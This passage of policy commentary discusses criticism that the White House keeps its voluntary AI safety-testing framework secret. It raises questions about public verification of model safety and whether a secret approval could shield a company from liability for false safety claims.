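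Cato and Nguyen largely agree about secrecy. The White House has refused to publish its framework for voluntary testing, and Nguyen complains that Congress, allies and the public therefore can't judge it. In the Cato Institute's *Cato's Londoño* (2026), Londoño asks how people will know that a model is safe if nobody outside the process can see the tests or the results. He also asks whether a company that made a false safety claim could still be liable for damage after the government had approved its model. The administration hasn't answered. Until it does, a company might try to use a secret approval as a defence in court.
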